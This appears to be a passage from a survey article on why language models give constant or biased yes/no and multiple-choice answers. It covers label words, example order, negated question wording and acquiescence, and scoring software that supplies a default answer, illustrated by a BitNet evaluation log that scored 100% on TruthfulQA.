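| yes/no | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.48 | **1.00** | **1.00** |
| cat/dog | 0.58 | **0.82** | 0.53 | **1.00** | 0.59 |
| easy/hard | **0.97** | 0.47 | **0.96** | 0.60 | 0.52 |
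| large/small | **1.00** | 0.51 | 0.62 | **0.97** | 0.48 |
| light/dark | **0.99** | **1.00** | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| clean/toxic | **1.00** | **1.00** | 0.43 | 0.61 | 0.46 |
| right/left | **1.00** | **1.00** | 0.20* | 0.01* | 0.48 |
| wet/dry | **0.99** | **1.00** | 0.48 | 0.31* | 0.66 |
| correct/wrong | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.78 | 0.51 |
| strong/weak | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.48 |

Leaving out the three cells with asterisks, 52 of 97 combinations of model and label pair collapsed. When "circle" was one of the labels, every model gave it as the answer to every question, while no model collapsed on strong/weak. With yes/no, Llama-3 and Qwen3.5 always answered Yes, and the other three models did so about half the time. Collapse depends on the model as well as the words, since LLaDA collapsed on 14 pairs and iLLaDA on four.

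The positive/negative row is surprising because those words suit film reviews, yet LLaDA, LLaDA-Instruct and Llama-3 were right only about half the time under the alternating order. The much smaller GPT-3 that Zhao and colleagues tested reached 93.4 percent on the same collection of reviews when the examples were in a good order. The prompt format may therefore be partly responsible. Guo and Yuan's earlier version had a space after the last "Answer:", and removing it changed the direction of the bias.

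### Where the favored word comes from

To find the cause, Guo and Yuan first tested each model without examples. They gave it only the query and "Answer:", then compared the probabilities of the two label words. In 33 of the 45 combinations of model and word pair that later collapsed, the constant answer was the word that had been more probable in this test.

A second test removed the query too, leaving only an empty answer slot. It covered only 37 combinations, because some label words consist of more than one token, and its result matched the collapse in 28. Circle/square matched for all five models in both tests. Excluding that pair leaves 28 matches out of 40 in the first test and 23 out of 32 in the second, so one unusual pair doesn't explain the result.

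Word frequency was a much worse predictor of which answer the model repeated. In 14 collapsed cases, one label word was at least 2.5 times as common as the other in ordinary text, and the model repeated the more common word in seven of them. This suggests that the preference doesn't simply follow word frequency, unlike GPT-3's preference for common tokens. But 14 cases are too few to rule out a moderate effect.

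Token length isn't the main cause either. Guo and Yuan added three pairs in which both words have the same number of tokens: new/old, moral/immoral and valid/invalid. Four of the five models still collapsed to "old", and four to "immoral".

A model's preference without examples is a better guide to which word it will collapse to than to whether it will collapse. With "positive" and "negative" as the labels and no examples, LLaDA gave "positive" an average probability of 0.77, and iLLaDA gave it 0.70. With examples, LLaDA collapsed to "positive", while iLLaDA got 87 to 96 percent right.

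Examples can also create a new preference. iLLaDA leaned toward "safe" without examples, but with four or more it never answered "safe" in any of 51 conditions. Guo and Yuan describe their evidence on the origin of the preference as observational, since they did not change a model's preference to see whether the collapse changed with it. They found that subtracting one offset per condition rebalanced the answers in every collapsed case they tried with eight examples, which supports the idea that a fixed preference produced the constant answers.

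In a follow-up with four labels instead of two, the label a model favored without examples matched the label it collapsed to in 144 of 435 cases. That is 33 percent, not far above the 25 percent expected by chance.

### What the number and order of examples change

As the number of examples grows, a model's preference for one label can persist, weaken or reverse, and all three happened with the labels "safe" and "unsafe". iLLaDA and Qwen3.5 answered "unsafe" at least 97 percent of the time with every number of examples from four to 30, and in every order tested. Llama-3 answered "safe" only 10 percent of the time with eight alternating examples, but that share rose gradually toward half with more examples. LLaDA leaned toward "unsafe" with fewer examples and switched to "safe" with 24 or more, but only when the number was even.

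The order of the examples alone could also reverse the answer. With eight examples alternating between "ancient" and "modern", LLaDA, LLaDA-Instruct and Llama-3 answered "ancient" at least 93 percent of the time. When the examples were grouped instead, all five models answered "modern" at least 83 percent of the time. LLaDA-Instruct likewise switched from "cat" to "dog".

No order of the examples was safest overall. Grouped examples produced a stronger average lean toward one answer than alternating examples in LLaDA, iLLaDA and Qwen3.5, but a weaker one in Llama-3 and LLaDA-Instruct.

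Some of these results contradict the preferences for recent and common labels found in GPT-3. An alternating prompt with an even number of examples ends on the second label, while one with an odd number ends on the first and contains one extra example of it. Those preferences should therefore make a model choose the first label more often after an odd number of examples. On true/false, Llama-3 instead chose the first label, "true", 79 to 91 percent of the time after even numbers of examples from ten upward, and 28 to 44 percent of the time after odd numbers.

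Guo and Yuan leave this unexplained. The model may be continuing the alternation, so that after "true, false, true, false" it predicts "true". In the main table, 48 of the 52 collapses were toward the first word of the pair, which is also the next word in the pattern. But alternation can't fully explain the collapses, because models often preferred that word without any examples, and they answered "circle" in every order.

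A mechanism that suppresses the most recent label could also contribute. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) reports such a mechanism in three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters. About two dozen attention heads, components that move information between positions in the text, lower that label's score. Disabling these heads biased the models toward the label. Suppression could explain the odd-and-even pattern, but it doesn't explain why LLaDA-Instruct answered "dog" after a run of examples ending in "dog".

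Models can still favor labels that appear late in the prompt. In *Seeing the Unseen* (2026), a study of detecting illicit advertising, models wrongly flagged more harmless posts when the illicit examples came near the end of the prompt.

### How far the collapse results reach

Unlike ordinary yes/no tests, Guo and Yuan's prompts contained no instruction or question, so a model had the harder task of working out from the examples which sentences counted as Yes. With circle/square, it had to learn an arbitrary code. A model might be able to identify a favorable review but not the shape that stood for it.

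Larger models are better at learning arbitrary labels from the examples in a prompt. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023) replaced ordinary labels with "foo" and "bar", and small models lost much more accuracy than large ones. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the versions of Google's PaLM with 8 and 62 billion parameters stayed near chance, while the 540-billion-parameter version scored well above it.

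The same study swapped the meanings of the labels in the examples. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 followed the swap, and its accuracy against the original labels fell from 90.3 to 22.5 percent. Small models mostly ignored the swap. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, tested eight open models of 1 to 12 billion parameters and found that none learned to use the swapped meanings. So when models of 8 or 9 billion parameters collapse on arbitrary label words, that is weak evidence about much larger models.

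The 20 pairs also used sentences from only two datasets, and each pair drew its examples from one fixed set. Guo and Yuan tried ten new shuffles in each of six cases, and the direction stayed the same in all 60 trials. They did not test how much the binary results depend on which sentences serve as examples.

### Model size and the number of examples

Reif and Schwartz give a broader picture, though of older models. They tested ten models of 7 to 40 billion parameters on 279 tasks, with up to 16 examples, and measured bias in two ways. The first was the *relative standard deviation* (RSD) of the per-label accuracies, which is their spread divided by the overall accuracy. On a label-balanced test with two labels it simplifies to

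RSD = |TPR − TNR| / (TPR + TNR)

A model that always gives the same answer has an RSD of 1. A model that gets 84 percent of one kind of question right and 36 percent of the other has an RSD of 0.4.

With two examples or none, every Llama-2 model had an average RSD of at least 0.6, and the base models were around 0.9. Eight examples lowered it to about 0.4, and adding more barely lowered it further. Larger models and those tuned to follow instructions had lower RSD.

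The second measure, the *bias score*, uses probabilities instead of labels. With two labels, it is the distance between the average probability of Yes and 0.5. Adding examples to the prompt reduced the bias score too, from as much as 0.25 with no examples to about 0.05 in the best case. But the score was often higher in larger and instruction-tuned models, even though their RSD was lower.

The two measures can rank models differently because the bias score depends on the model's confidence and RSD doesn't. Suppose a model always gives Yes a probability of 0.55. It answers Yes every time, so its RSD is 1, but its bias score is 0.05. Suppose a second model always gives its chosen answer a probability of 0.99, and gets every Yes-question and 80 percent of the No-questions right. Its RSD is 0.11, but its bias score is about 0.10, twice the first model's.

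The choice of examples also mattered a great deal. Reif and Schwartz tried five sets of eight examples per task with the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2. The average RSD was 0.38 when they used the best-performing set for each task and 1.08 when they used the worst. A tester who uses only one set could therefore mistake the effect of an unlucky choice of examples for a lack of ability in the model.

*RBCorr* (Bhatt and Ivanova, 2026) found a similar pattern in 12 newer models of up to 70 billion parameters. Larger and instruction-tuned versions usually divided their answers more evenly between the labels. With two examples in the prompt, the models still leaned moderately toward No on yes/no questions. The base version of Llama-3.1-8B gave one label to 91 percent of a balanced set of reading questions and got 59.0 percent right. The instruction-tuned version gave one label to 63 percent and got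 86.6 percent right.

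## How the wording of the question fixes the response

A model's answer can also depend on how the question is phrased, even when the labels are always Yes and No and the prompt contains no examples. "Is it incorrect that the shop is open?" and "Is it not correct that the shop is open?" have the same literal meaning, but many people would take the second as a request to confirm that the shop is open. A model that interprets it that way will give the opposite label from one that interprets it literally.

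### One inference, many questions

*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, 2026) measured how a question's wording affects the response, using 14,320 prompts about what follows from statements containing "probably", "might" or "must". One prompt states that Savir must be at the party and asks, "Is it true that it is probable that Savir will be at the party?" The correct answer is Yes, but it becomes No if "false" replaces "true".

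The prompts came from 15 templates. The conclusion follows from the premises in 11 of them but not in the other four, one of which has "might" in the premise and "probably" in the conclusion. The researchers asked about each inference using five question forms, each with an affirmative and a negated version, and varied the names and activities.

The tests covered 29 models, from one with 270 million parameters to commercial systems such as Claude Opus 4.7. Each model answered each prompt once, with written reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting where the model allowed it. A program read only the first token of the reply and counted anything other than Yes or No as wrong. The results therefore describe quick answers, and the same models might do better if they could reason first.

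The table shows the average accuracy of all 29 models.

| Affirmative question | Accuracy | Negated question | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it true that…? | 71.0% | Is it false that…? | 58.4% |
| Is it correct that…? | 69.9% | Is it incorrect that…? | 56.0% |
| Is it probable that…? | 71.4% | Is it not probable that…? | 56.5% |
| Is it valid to conclude that…? | 67.6% | Is it invalid to conclude that…? | 48.8% |
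| Does it follow that…? | 67.7% | Does it not follow that…? | 29.2% |

The affirmative forms score within four points of each other, while "Does it not follow that…?" scores almost 20 points below every other form. 21 of the 29 models did at least 10 points worse on it than on the other negated questions.

Neither column is label-balanced by itself. The conclusion follows in 11 of 15 templates, so a model that always answered Yes would score 73 percent on the affirmative questions and 27 percent on the negated ones. The average model scored slightly below 73 percent on every affirmative form, and its 29.2 percent on "Does it not follow that…?" is also close to the 27 percent for a constant Yes.

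In the strongest models, though, the low score had a different cause. Gemma 4 31B got about 98 percent of the affirmative questions right, including those where the correct answer was No, so it wasn't answering Yes to everything. Yet it scored only 50 percent on "Does it follow that…?" and "Does it not follow that…?" combined, which means it got nearly all of the negated questions wrong. It almost always gave the same answer whether or not the question contained "not". A model that always does this gets exactly one question in each pair right and scores 50 percent, however accurate it is on the affirmative questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also scored 50 percent on this pair of forms, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 51 percent.

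### What "Is it not…?" asks for

To isolate the effect of the word "not", Hasan and colleagues added two more negated questions, "Is it not correct that…?" and "Is it not valid to conclude that…?", and compared them with the versions that use "incorrect" and "invalid". Average accuracy was 52.3 percent with the prefix "in-" and 33.6 percent with "not", and 25 of the 29 models did better with the prefix.

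The gap was much larger in some of the best models. The last column of the next table shows the scores on the "not" questions if we assume that Yes means "yes, it is correct".

| Model | Yes rate, prefix | Yes rate, "not" | Accuracy, prefix | Accuracy, "not" | Accuracy, "not", rescored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.5% | 84.5% | 78.5% | 17.5% | 82.5% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 9.9% | 75.6% | 77.6% | 13.7% | 86.3% |
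| Claude Opus 4.7 | 10.0% | 66.4% | 78.1% | 20.8% | 79.2% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 18.1% | 56.5% | 91.5% | 37.2% | 62.8% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.3% | 36.0% | 72.3% | 42.6% | 57.4% |

Sonnet answered Yes 23.5 percent of the time with one wording and 84.5 percent with a logically equivalent one. Someone who tested only one wording would conclude that Sonnet is strongly biased toward No or toward Yes, depending on which they used.

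Hasan and colleagues suggest that "Is it not…?" can sound like a rhetorical question that invites agreement. The rescored column supports this for the first three models, which score slightly higher under that reading than on the prefix questions. These models may have answered the question as many English speakers would, in which case the answer key counted those answers as errors.

Opus's accuracy and Yes rate together imply that it answered Yes to about 81 percent of the "not" questions where the conclusion followed and only about 26 percent of those where it didn't. It was therefore still judging the inference, but reporting its judgment with the opposite label. The high scores in the rescored column are not enough to rule out that "not" just made these models more likely to say Yes, because a constant Yes would score 73 percent there. DeepSeek-R1 32B did give a nearly constant answer,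 saying Yes 98.3 percent of the time under both wordings.

Takayama, Ohagi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Effect of Question Wording Variations on Answer Consistency*, paraphrased yes/no questions in four ways and also found that many models answered Yes more often when the wording sought agreement. Replacing a word with its opposite caused particular trouble. Their analysis suggests that some of these tendencies exist before post-training, so training a model to be an agreeable assistant is probably not the only cause.

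However, the rhetorical reading doesn't explain everything. "Is it not probable that…?" should invite agreement too, but the models averaged 56.5 percent on it, about the same as on "Is it incorrect that…?" Hasan and colleagues conclude that the difficulty comes from attaching "not" to the phrase about the inference, as in "does it not follow", rather than from the word itself. Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-20b also fit neither reading well, which suggests that they switched between the two.

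Changes to the premises usually mattered less. For 23 of the 29 models, replacing the letters X and Y with names from any of seven nationality groups moved accuracy by less than five points. But one change of scenario had a large effect on Qwen3 14B. If Savir will probably be at the party and Ashwin will probably be at the party, it doesn't follow that they will probably both be there. Qwen3 14B correctly answered No to every affirmative question of this kind. When the premises were instead that Savir will probably attend an event and will probably give a presentation, it answered No only 4 percent of the time.

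The answer key counts No as correct in both scenarios, but this is debatable for the second. If the presentation is part of the event, anyone who gives it also attends, and the conclusion follows. Qwen3 14B's answer may reflect that reasonable assumption, or it may be an effect of the wording.

### Do models lean toward Yes or No?

People who answer surveys tend to agree with whatever statement the question contains. Survey researchers call this *acquiescence bias* and put its size at around 10 percent. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) tests whether language models have the same bias, using 37,975 variations of English, German and Polish questions about legal documents.

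Braun asked five models each question in five ways. The neutral version named two options, as in "What kind of clause is this? Just answer 'Valid' or 'Void'." The other four asked "Is this clause valid?", "Do you agree that this clause is valid?", "Don't you agree…?" and "Do you disagree…?", and required a Yes or No.

In English, all five models gave more negative answers to the direct yes/no question than to the neutral version. GPT-4o chose the second option, the equivalent of "Void", 1,265 times out of 3,394 in the neutral version, but answered No 2,145 times to the yes/no question. The models showed no consistent pattern in German or Polish. Asking for agreement in German raised the number of negative answers from 163 to 600 for Mistral-Small-24B but lowered it from 342 to 148 for Gemma 2.

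Braun concludes that in English the models lean toward the word No, whether it signals agreement or disagreement, but the published counts don't show that this holds in both cases. The table shows how often each model rejected the description in the question, by answering No to the first two yes/no versions or Yes to "Do you disagree…?"

| Model | Second option, neutral | No to "Is it…?" | No to "Do you agree…?" | Yes to "Do you disagree…?" |
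|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 479 | 1,391 | 1,115 | 2,004 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 690 | 2,088 | 1,978 | 2,660 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 409 | 996 | 837 | 1,789 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1,626 | 2,131 | 2,105 | 3,125 |
| GPT-4o | 1,265 | 2,145 | 1,977 | 1,918 |

Every model rejected the description more often in all three yes/no versions than in the neutral one, even when rejecting it meant answering Yes. For "Do you disagree…?", Braun compared the number of No answers with how often the model had chosen the second option. The comparison should have been with the first option, because answering No to that question means accepting it.

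A consistent model answers No to exactly one of the "agree" and "disagree" questions about each text, so half of its answers should be No. GPT-4o answered No 51 percent of the time. The other four models did so only 35 to 40 percent of the time, so if they favored either word, it was Yes.

The models seem to have rejected suggested descriptions, whereas people tend to accept them. This conclusion depends on the neutral version of the question being a fair baseline, and that version always listed the same option first. Llama-3.1-8B chose that option 86 percent of the time. If it did so partly because the option came first, it would appear to become more negative once the question stopped listing two options.

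The direction of the lean also varies in other research. In Hasan and colleagues' data, 15 models were more accurate on questions whose answer was Yes, and 14 on those whose answer was No. Even within the Qwen3 family, the models with 0.6, 1.7 and 8 billion parameters leaned toward Yes, while those with 4, 14 and 32 billion leaned toward No. The lean also depends on the inference. When asked whether "probably" implies "might", 28 of 29 models leaned toward Yes, but only 12 did when asked whether "might" implies "probably".

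*Estimating and Correcting Yes-No Bias in Language Models* tested 16 open models and also found that the bias varied widely and did not match the human tendency to say Yes. By contrast, *Systematic Bias in Large Language Models* found a consistent negative lean when it compared two-label answers with ratings on a scale. It covered value statements and the sentiment of texts, so its result may be specific to those kinds of judgments.

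Some of the disagreement probably comes from the wording each study chose. Huang (2026), in *The yes-no bias of large language models reflects answer order and wording*, reaches that conclusion about moral dilemmas and describes the effect with a short formula:

P = σ((θ ± m) / s)

σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The term m measures how much the question's framing affects the model, and s reflects how decisive the model's moral judgments are. Because m can be added or subtracted, the same model can seem to favor Yes under one framing and No under another. Huang therefore recommends asking each question under several framings before concluding what a model values.

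### Options the question leaves out

A question can also push a model toward one answer by omitting the correct one. Ling, Tang and colleagues studied this in *Instruction Boundary* (2025) with 1,240 logic questions. The correct answer was Unknown for half of them, because the facts given did not settle the matter, and True or False for the rest. One prompt listed all three options. Another left out Unknown and told the model to reply with 1 or 2.

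A model that followed the second prompt could score at most 50 percent, because half of the questions no longer had a correct option. GPT-3.5-turbo mostly followed it. Its accuracy on the True and False questions rose from 21 to 61 percent, but its accuracy on the Unknown questions fell from 76 to 8 percent, so its overall score dropped from 49 to 35 percent.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, by contrast, indicated that the answer was unknown more often when the prompt did not offer that option. It did so on 80 percent of the Unknown questions, up from 52 percent with the option, and its overall score rose from 46 to 53 percent. The scoring program counted replies with words such as "insufficient" and "unclear" as Unknown even if they contained neither permitted number, so a model could score higher by ignoring the instruction.

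Some models chose certain labels far more often than others. GPT-4o answered True to 77 percent of the questions, although True could be correct for at most half, and answered False to fewer than 1 percent. Llama-3.1-8B never answered False.

The clearest constant answers appeared when Ling and colleagues added a one-sentence hint that the answer was Unknown. GPT-3.5-turbo and Llama-3.1-8B then answered Unknown every time, and both scored exactly 50.00 percent. GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash followed the hint on most questions and scored between 51 and 57 percent.

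It would be harsh to call this a failure of reasoning, since the models had been told the answer and it is reasonable to accept information from a user. But a model that could solve the problems should have noticed that the hint was often wrong. Lack of ability was probably part of the problem, because the two models got only 21 and 18 percent of the True and False questions right when they had all three options and no hint.

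*Wait, that's not an option* tested the same conflict with multiple-choice questions that had no valid option, covering arithmetic, specialist knowledge and medical decisions. Post-trained models often chose one of the invalid options anyway. Base models were better at declining, especially the larger ones. People given similar questions also tended to follow the instructions, so choosing an invalid option isn't good evidence that a model or a person doesn't know the answer. The habit is still dangerous in medical decisions, because the person asking may not realize that the right option is missing.

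### An instruction not to choose

Instructions about the format of the reply can have an even stronger effect. In *Elicitation format changes zero-shot classification accuracy in a medical vision-language model*, Sinhal, Sinhal and Sinhal (2026) asked MedGemma-27b, a medical model that accepts images, to sort microscope images of bowel tissue into nine classes. One prompt asked for the three most likely classes, with a probability for each. Others asked for a probability for all nine classes and forbade "commentary, reasoning, a chosen answer" to make the reply easy for a program to read. The researchers took the class with the highest probability as the model's answer.

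In a first trial on 100 images spread evenly across the classes, the model put 98 or 99 of every 100 responses in a single class when given either of two prompts that forbade a chosen answer. About 11 percent of its answers were correct, or one in nine, which is what a constant answer scores on a balanced test with nine labels.

Those two prompts did not describe what the classes look like. Adding descriptions helped somewhat. But in a full test on more than 17,000 images from two sources, the model still put 76 to 81 percent of its answers in one class and never used two of the nine classes. Its accuracy was 22 percent on images from one source and 27 percent on images from the other, compared with 38 and 42 percent when it named its top three.

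The drop could have come from the prohibition or from the harder task of giving nine probabilities. Sinhal and colleagues tested this by removing the prohibition but still asking for all nine probabilities, using 1,800 images from each source. Accuracy rose by about 19 points on both sets of images, and the most common class received only 21 to 26 percent of the answers. The model wrote much longer replies without the prohibition, so the researchers raised the length limit for both versions, which made almost no difference to the version with the prohibition.

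A further test replaced the tissue images with a plain gray square. The model gave all nine classes a probability of zero every time with the prohibition and never without it. When asked for its top three, it nearly always put "background" first, with a probability of 70 percent, which is a sensible guess for an empty image.

The prompt instructed MedGemma not to state a choice, but it also required nine probabilities, which could still have differed from one image to the next. So Sinhal and colleagues are too generous when they describe the model as having stopped choosing, "which is what the instruction literally asks for". Three other models given the same prompt lost only 2 to 5 points compared with naming their top three, while MedGemma lost about 20. The instruction triggered the failure, but most of the models could follow it and still classify the images.

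It isn't clear which part of the prohibition caused the failure. The researchers suspect the ban on reasoning, since the model wrote about 480 tokens per reply without the prohibition and 86 with it. But its top-three replies averaged only 37 tokens and were about as accurate as the long ones, so it didn't need to write out its reasoning to classify the images. Naming a most likely class may have been enough. The researchers propose next testing a prompt that permits reasoning but still forbids a chosen answer, which would help separate the two explanations.

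## How scoring software turns a failure into a constant answer

Scoring software can supply an answer whenever a model fails to give one, and it may supply the same answer every time. For example, MedGemma gave all nine tissue classes a probability of zero. A program that picks the class with the highest probability would still return one of them, usually the first in the list.

### From scores to a recorded choice

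Many researchers score models with the lm-evaluation-harness, a free program from the research group EleutherAI. On most multiple-choice tests, the harness doesn't ask the model to write an answer. It appends each option to the question in turn and computes how probable the model finds it. EleutherAI's *Multiple Choice Normalization* describes the basic score, which adds up the logarithms of the probabilities of the option's tokens:

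score = ln P(token 1) + ln P(token 2) + …

An option made of two tokens with probabilities 0.5 and 0.2 scores ln 0.5 + ln 0.2, or about −2.3. Each extra token usually lowers the sum, so short options tend to score higher. In a yes/no test, a label with more tokens can be at a disadvantage on every question, which acts as a label offset. The harness therefore also reports a second accuracy, with each score divided by the option's length.

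The harness then puts the scores in a list and calls argmax, which returns the position of the largest value. If that position matches the answer key, the model gets the point. Argmax always returns a position, even when no score is the largest.

| Scores for options 1 and 2 | Option recorded |
|---|---|
| −4.1 and −2.3 | 2 |
| −2.3 and −2.3 | 1 |
| NaN and NaN | 1 |
| −2.3 and NaN | 2 |

A computer returns *NaN*, meaning "not a number", for undefined arithmetic such as infinity minus infinity. The harness uses the argmax function from NumPy, a mathematics library. This function treats NaN as larger than any number and returns the first position in a tie. The harness therefore picks an option scored NaN over one with a valid score, and if every option is scored NaN, it picks the first one every time.

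### The BitNet log

This probably happened in May 2025 to a user called pengaaa, who was testing BitNet b1.58 2B4T, a Microsoft model whose weights take only the values −1, 0 and 1. The user posted the harness's log on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, under the title *Run inference with lm-evaluation-harness generated strange accuracy results*, and asked what had gone wrong. The last column of the table gives the scores from Microsoft's official page for the model, *bitnet-b1.58-2B-4T*.

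| Test | Task | Questions | Score in the log | Official score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIQA | Choose between two ways to do an everyday task | 1,838 | 49.51% | 77.09% |
| WinoGrande | Choose between two words to fill a blank | 1,267 | 49.57% | 71.90% |
| HellaSwag | Choose the best of four endings | 10,042 | 25.04% | 68.44% |
| TruthfulQA MC1 | Choose the one true answer among several | 817 | 100.00% | 45.31% (version not stated) |
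| GSM8K | Write the answer to a mathematics problem | 1,319 | 0.00% | 58.38% |

The first three scores, which correspond to 910, 628 and 2,515 correct answers, are all close to what guessing would give. But guessing would not get all 817 TruthfulQA questions right. *New improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, a post by the test's makers, explains that MC1 pairs each correct answer with four or five incorrect ones. The copy of the data that the harness uses lists the correct answer first in every question, so a program that always picks the first option gets a perfect score.

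Other lines in the log suggest what kind of failure it was. On both PIQA and HellaSwag, accuracy was the same to four decimal places whether or not the harness divided the scores by length. If the options had tied at an ordinary value, such as −5, dividing by length would have broken most of the ties and changed the accuracy. Scores of zero would have stayed tied, but they would also have given an ordinary number for MC2, another version of TruthfulQA, which measures the share of probability that goes to true answers. MC2 is NaN in the log. The remaining possibilities are that the scores were themselves NaN or that they were minus infinity, which would make MC2 zero divided by zero. Argmax returns the first position in either case.

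The zero on GSM8K also fits this explanation, because that test has no list of options from which the harness could supply an answer. If the model's output was NaN at every step, the text generator would also have picked the first item in BitNet's vocabulary, which is an exclamation mark. A reply of only exclamation marks would contain no number to match. Such replies would also explain why BitNet's written answers to TruthfulQA had no words in common with any of the reference answers.

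This diagnosis is an inference, since no reply in the thread confirms a cause and the log doesn't include individual answers. Anyone with the answer keys can check it. If it is right, the first option should be correct for exactly 910 PIQA questions, 628 WinoGrande questions and 2,515 HellaSwag questions.

The model itself works. BitNet's developers wrote in another thread, *Eval numbers for Llama 3.2 1B in Table 1 don't match Meta's*, that their published scores came from the same harness. The number format is a likely cause of the failure. The tester loaded the model in float16, which can't hold a number above 65,504, while Microsoft's example code uses bfloat16, which goes up to about 3 × 10³⁸. BitNet squares some of its internal values, so a value of 256 would become 65,536 and overflow to infinity, and later steps could turn infinity into NaN. But the model also needs a special version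 of the library that runs it, and a mistake in installing that version might cause the same failure. Rerunning the test with only the number format changed would help separate the two explanations.

GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, can have the same weakness as TruthfulQA. *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025) reports that some open-source evaluation programs put every correct answer in option A by default, so a model that returned only NaN could get a perfect score there too. Working models also consistently did better when the correct answer came first.

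### Finding a label in written text

When the model writes its own reply, a program has to find the label in it. Suppose the program records Yes if the reply contains the letters "yes" anywhere, and No otherwise.

| Reply | Label recorded |
|---|---|
| (empty) | No |
| "I can't tell from this." | No |
| "True." | No |
| "Yesterday's reading was lower, so no." | Yes |
| "Is it yes or no? The facts don't support it, so no." | Yes |

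Under this rule, a model that returns nothing appears to answer No every time. A model appears to answer Yes every time if it discusses both labels before deciding, or if the program leaves the prompt in the output, because the instruction "Answer Yes or No" contains "yes". Some software returns the prompt and the reply together, and Microsoft's example code for BitNet includes a step that removes the prompt. Written reasoning causes a similar problem, and EleutherAI's *lm-eval 0.4.12* (2026) has a setting that removes it before scoring.

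A stricter rule can fail in the opposite way, by rejecting valid answers. In their study of label words, Guo and Yuan found that a parser that read only the first token missed multi-token labels. Qwen3.5 writes "toxic" as "to" and "xic", so the parser read only "to". In one condition, LLaDA answered "ancient" to all 200 queries, but the parser read only "an" each time and recorded an "ancient" rate of zero. Anyone who saw only that rate would conclude that the model always answered "modern". Because unreadable replies counted as wrong, the parser would also have turned a score of 50 percent into zero.

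Capital letters caused a subtler parsing error. Llama-3 wrote "TRUE" and "FALSE" where the prompt used lower case. After Guo and Yuan corrected the parser, the model's rate of "true" answers in one condition rose from 25 to 85 percent, which showed that its apparent lean toward "false" was a strong lean toward "true".

Guo and Yuan parsed the replies from all 1,624 conditions again as whole words, ignoring capitals and blank lines. For each condition, they kept the old or new parse, whichever left fewer replies unreadable. This rule is convenient but a little risky, since a parser that wrongly detects labels will also leave few replies unreadable. They checked three of the corrected conditions by hand.

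Some replies really did contain neither label. With "right" and "left" as the labels, Qwen3.5 sometimes answered "wrong" or "middle". iLLaDA gave neither label for 37 to 80 percent of queries, depending on the number of examples, but when it did give a label, it was correct 90 to 100 percent of the time. With eight examples it answered "right" only 20 percent of the time, mostly because so many replies contained neither label. The earlier table of label words marks that result with an asterisk because it could be mistaken for a strong preference for "left".

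### When the parsing rule decides the score

In Hasan and colleagues' study of probability words, 61.5 percent of the replies from DeepSeek-R1 7B did not begin with Yes or No. Counting these as wrong gave the model an accuracy of 20.2 percent, far below chance. Nearly all of the remaining replies were Yes, so the model got almost none of the questions whose correct answer was No right.

The next table shows estimated scores for the same replies under four rules, per 1,000 questions. The estimates assume that the correct answer was Yes for half of the questions and that every readable reply was Yes, which is very nearly true. On those assumptions, the model gave 202 correct answers, 183 incorrect ones and 615 unreadable replies.

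| Treatment of unreadable replies | Correct | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Count as wrong | 202 of 1,000 | 20.2% |
| Leave out | 202 of 385 | 52.5% |
| Record as Yes | 500 of 1,000 | 50.0% |
| Record as No | 519 of 1,000 | 51.9% |

The last three scores all look like guessing, and the third comes from a constant Yes that the program would have mostly supplied itself. None of the four scores alone shows that the model usually failed to give a label and almost always chose Yes when it gave one.

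The problem was even more serious for Qwen3 4B, which failed to follow the format in up to 96 percent of its replies. If all of those counted as wrong, it could score at most 4 percent. When Hasan and colleagues instead restricted its output to Yes or No, it scored 56.9 percent but favored No. It got about 84 percent of questions right when the correct answer was No, but only 27 percent when it was Yes.

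The restriction may have created this bias, because a slight preference between two very improbable labels could decide every answer. The researchers argue that it did not, because the model could still choose either label, but that does not rule out this effect. The 56.9 percent is a real measurement, but of a choice the model rarely made unless forced.

Differences in scoring matter even when nothing is broken. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* compared several implementations of MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, and found that they gave the same models widely different scores and even ranked them differently.

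### Checks that catch these faults

The most useful precaution is to save the raw output, meaning the score of every option or the full text of every reply. A few lines of it from the BitNet run would probably have revealed the problem. The program should also stop with an error when a score is NaN or infinite, instead of passing it to argmax.

Testers should put replies without a label in a separate category and report how many there were for each correct answer. Across the 29 models that Hasan and colleagues tested, 3.2 percent of replies were unreadable when the correct answer was Yes and 3.4 percent when it was No. Counting them as wrong therefore lowered accuracy on both kinds of question about equally on average. That average hides exceptions like DeepSeek-R1 7B, so testers should also report the counts for each model.

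Shuffling the options prevents a perfect score like BitNet's. The version of *TruthfulQA* in EvalScope, another evaluation program, shuffles the answers, so always picking the first would score near chance. On a two-option test such as PIQA, though, shuffling barely changes the score. Swapping the two options in every question would take a program that always picked the first from 910 correct answers to 928, so the tester has to compare the individual choices before and after the swap. A program that always picked the first option would switch to the other answer on all 1,838 questions, one that guessed at random would switch on about half, and a model that could answer the questions correctly would rarely switch.

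*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) shuffled the answer options on 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test, which has five options per question. Shuffling changed whether the answer was right on 0.5 to 6.2 percent of questions for the strongest models and 25 to 30 percent for small ones. The small models gained about as many correct answers as they lost, which the study takes as a sign of randomness rather than a preferred position. But a model that always chose A would also have about equal gains and losses, with the result changing on roughly 32 percent of questions. Counting how often a model chooses each letter is a better test for a constant answer. The study also did this and found no significant departure from an even spread.

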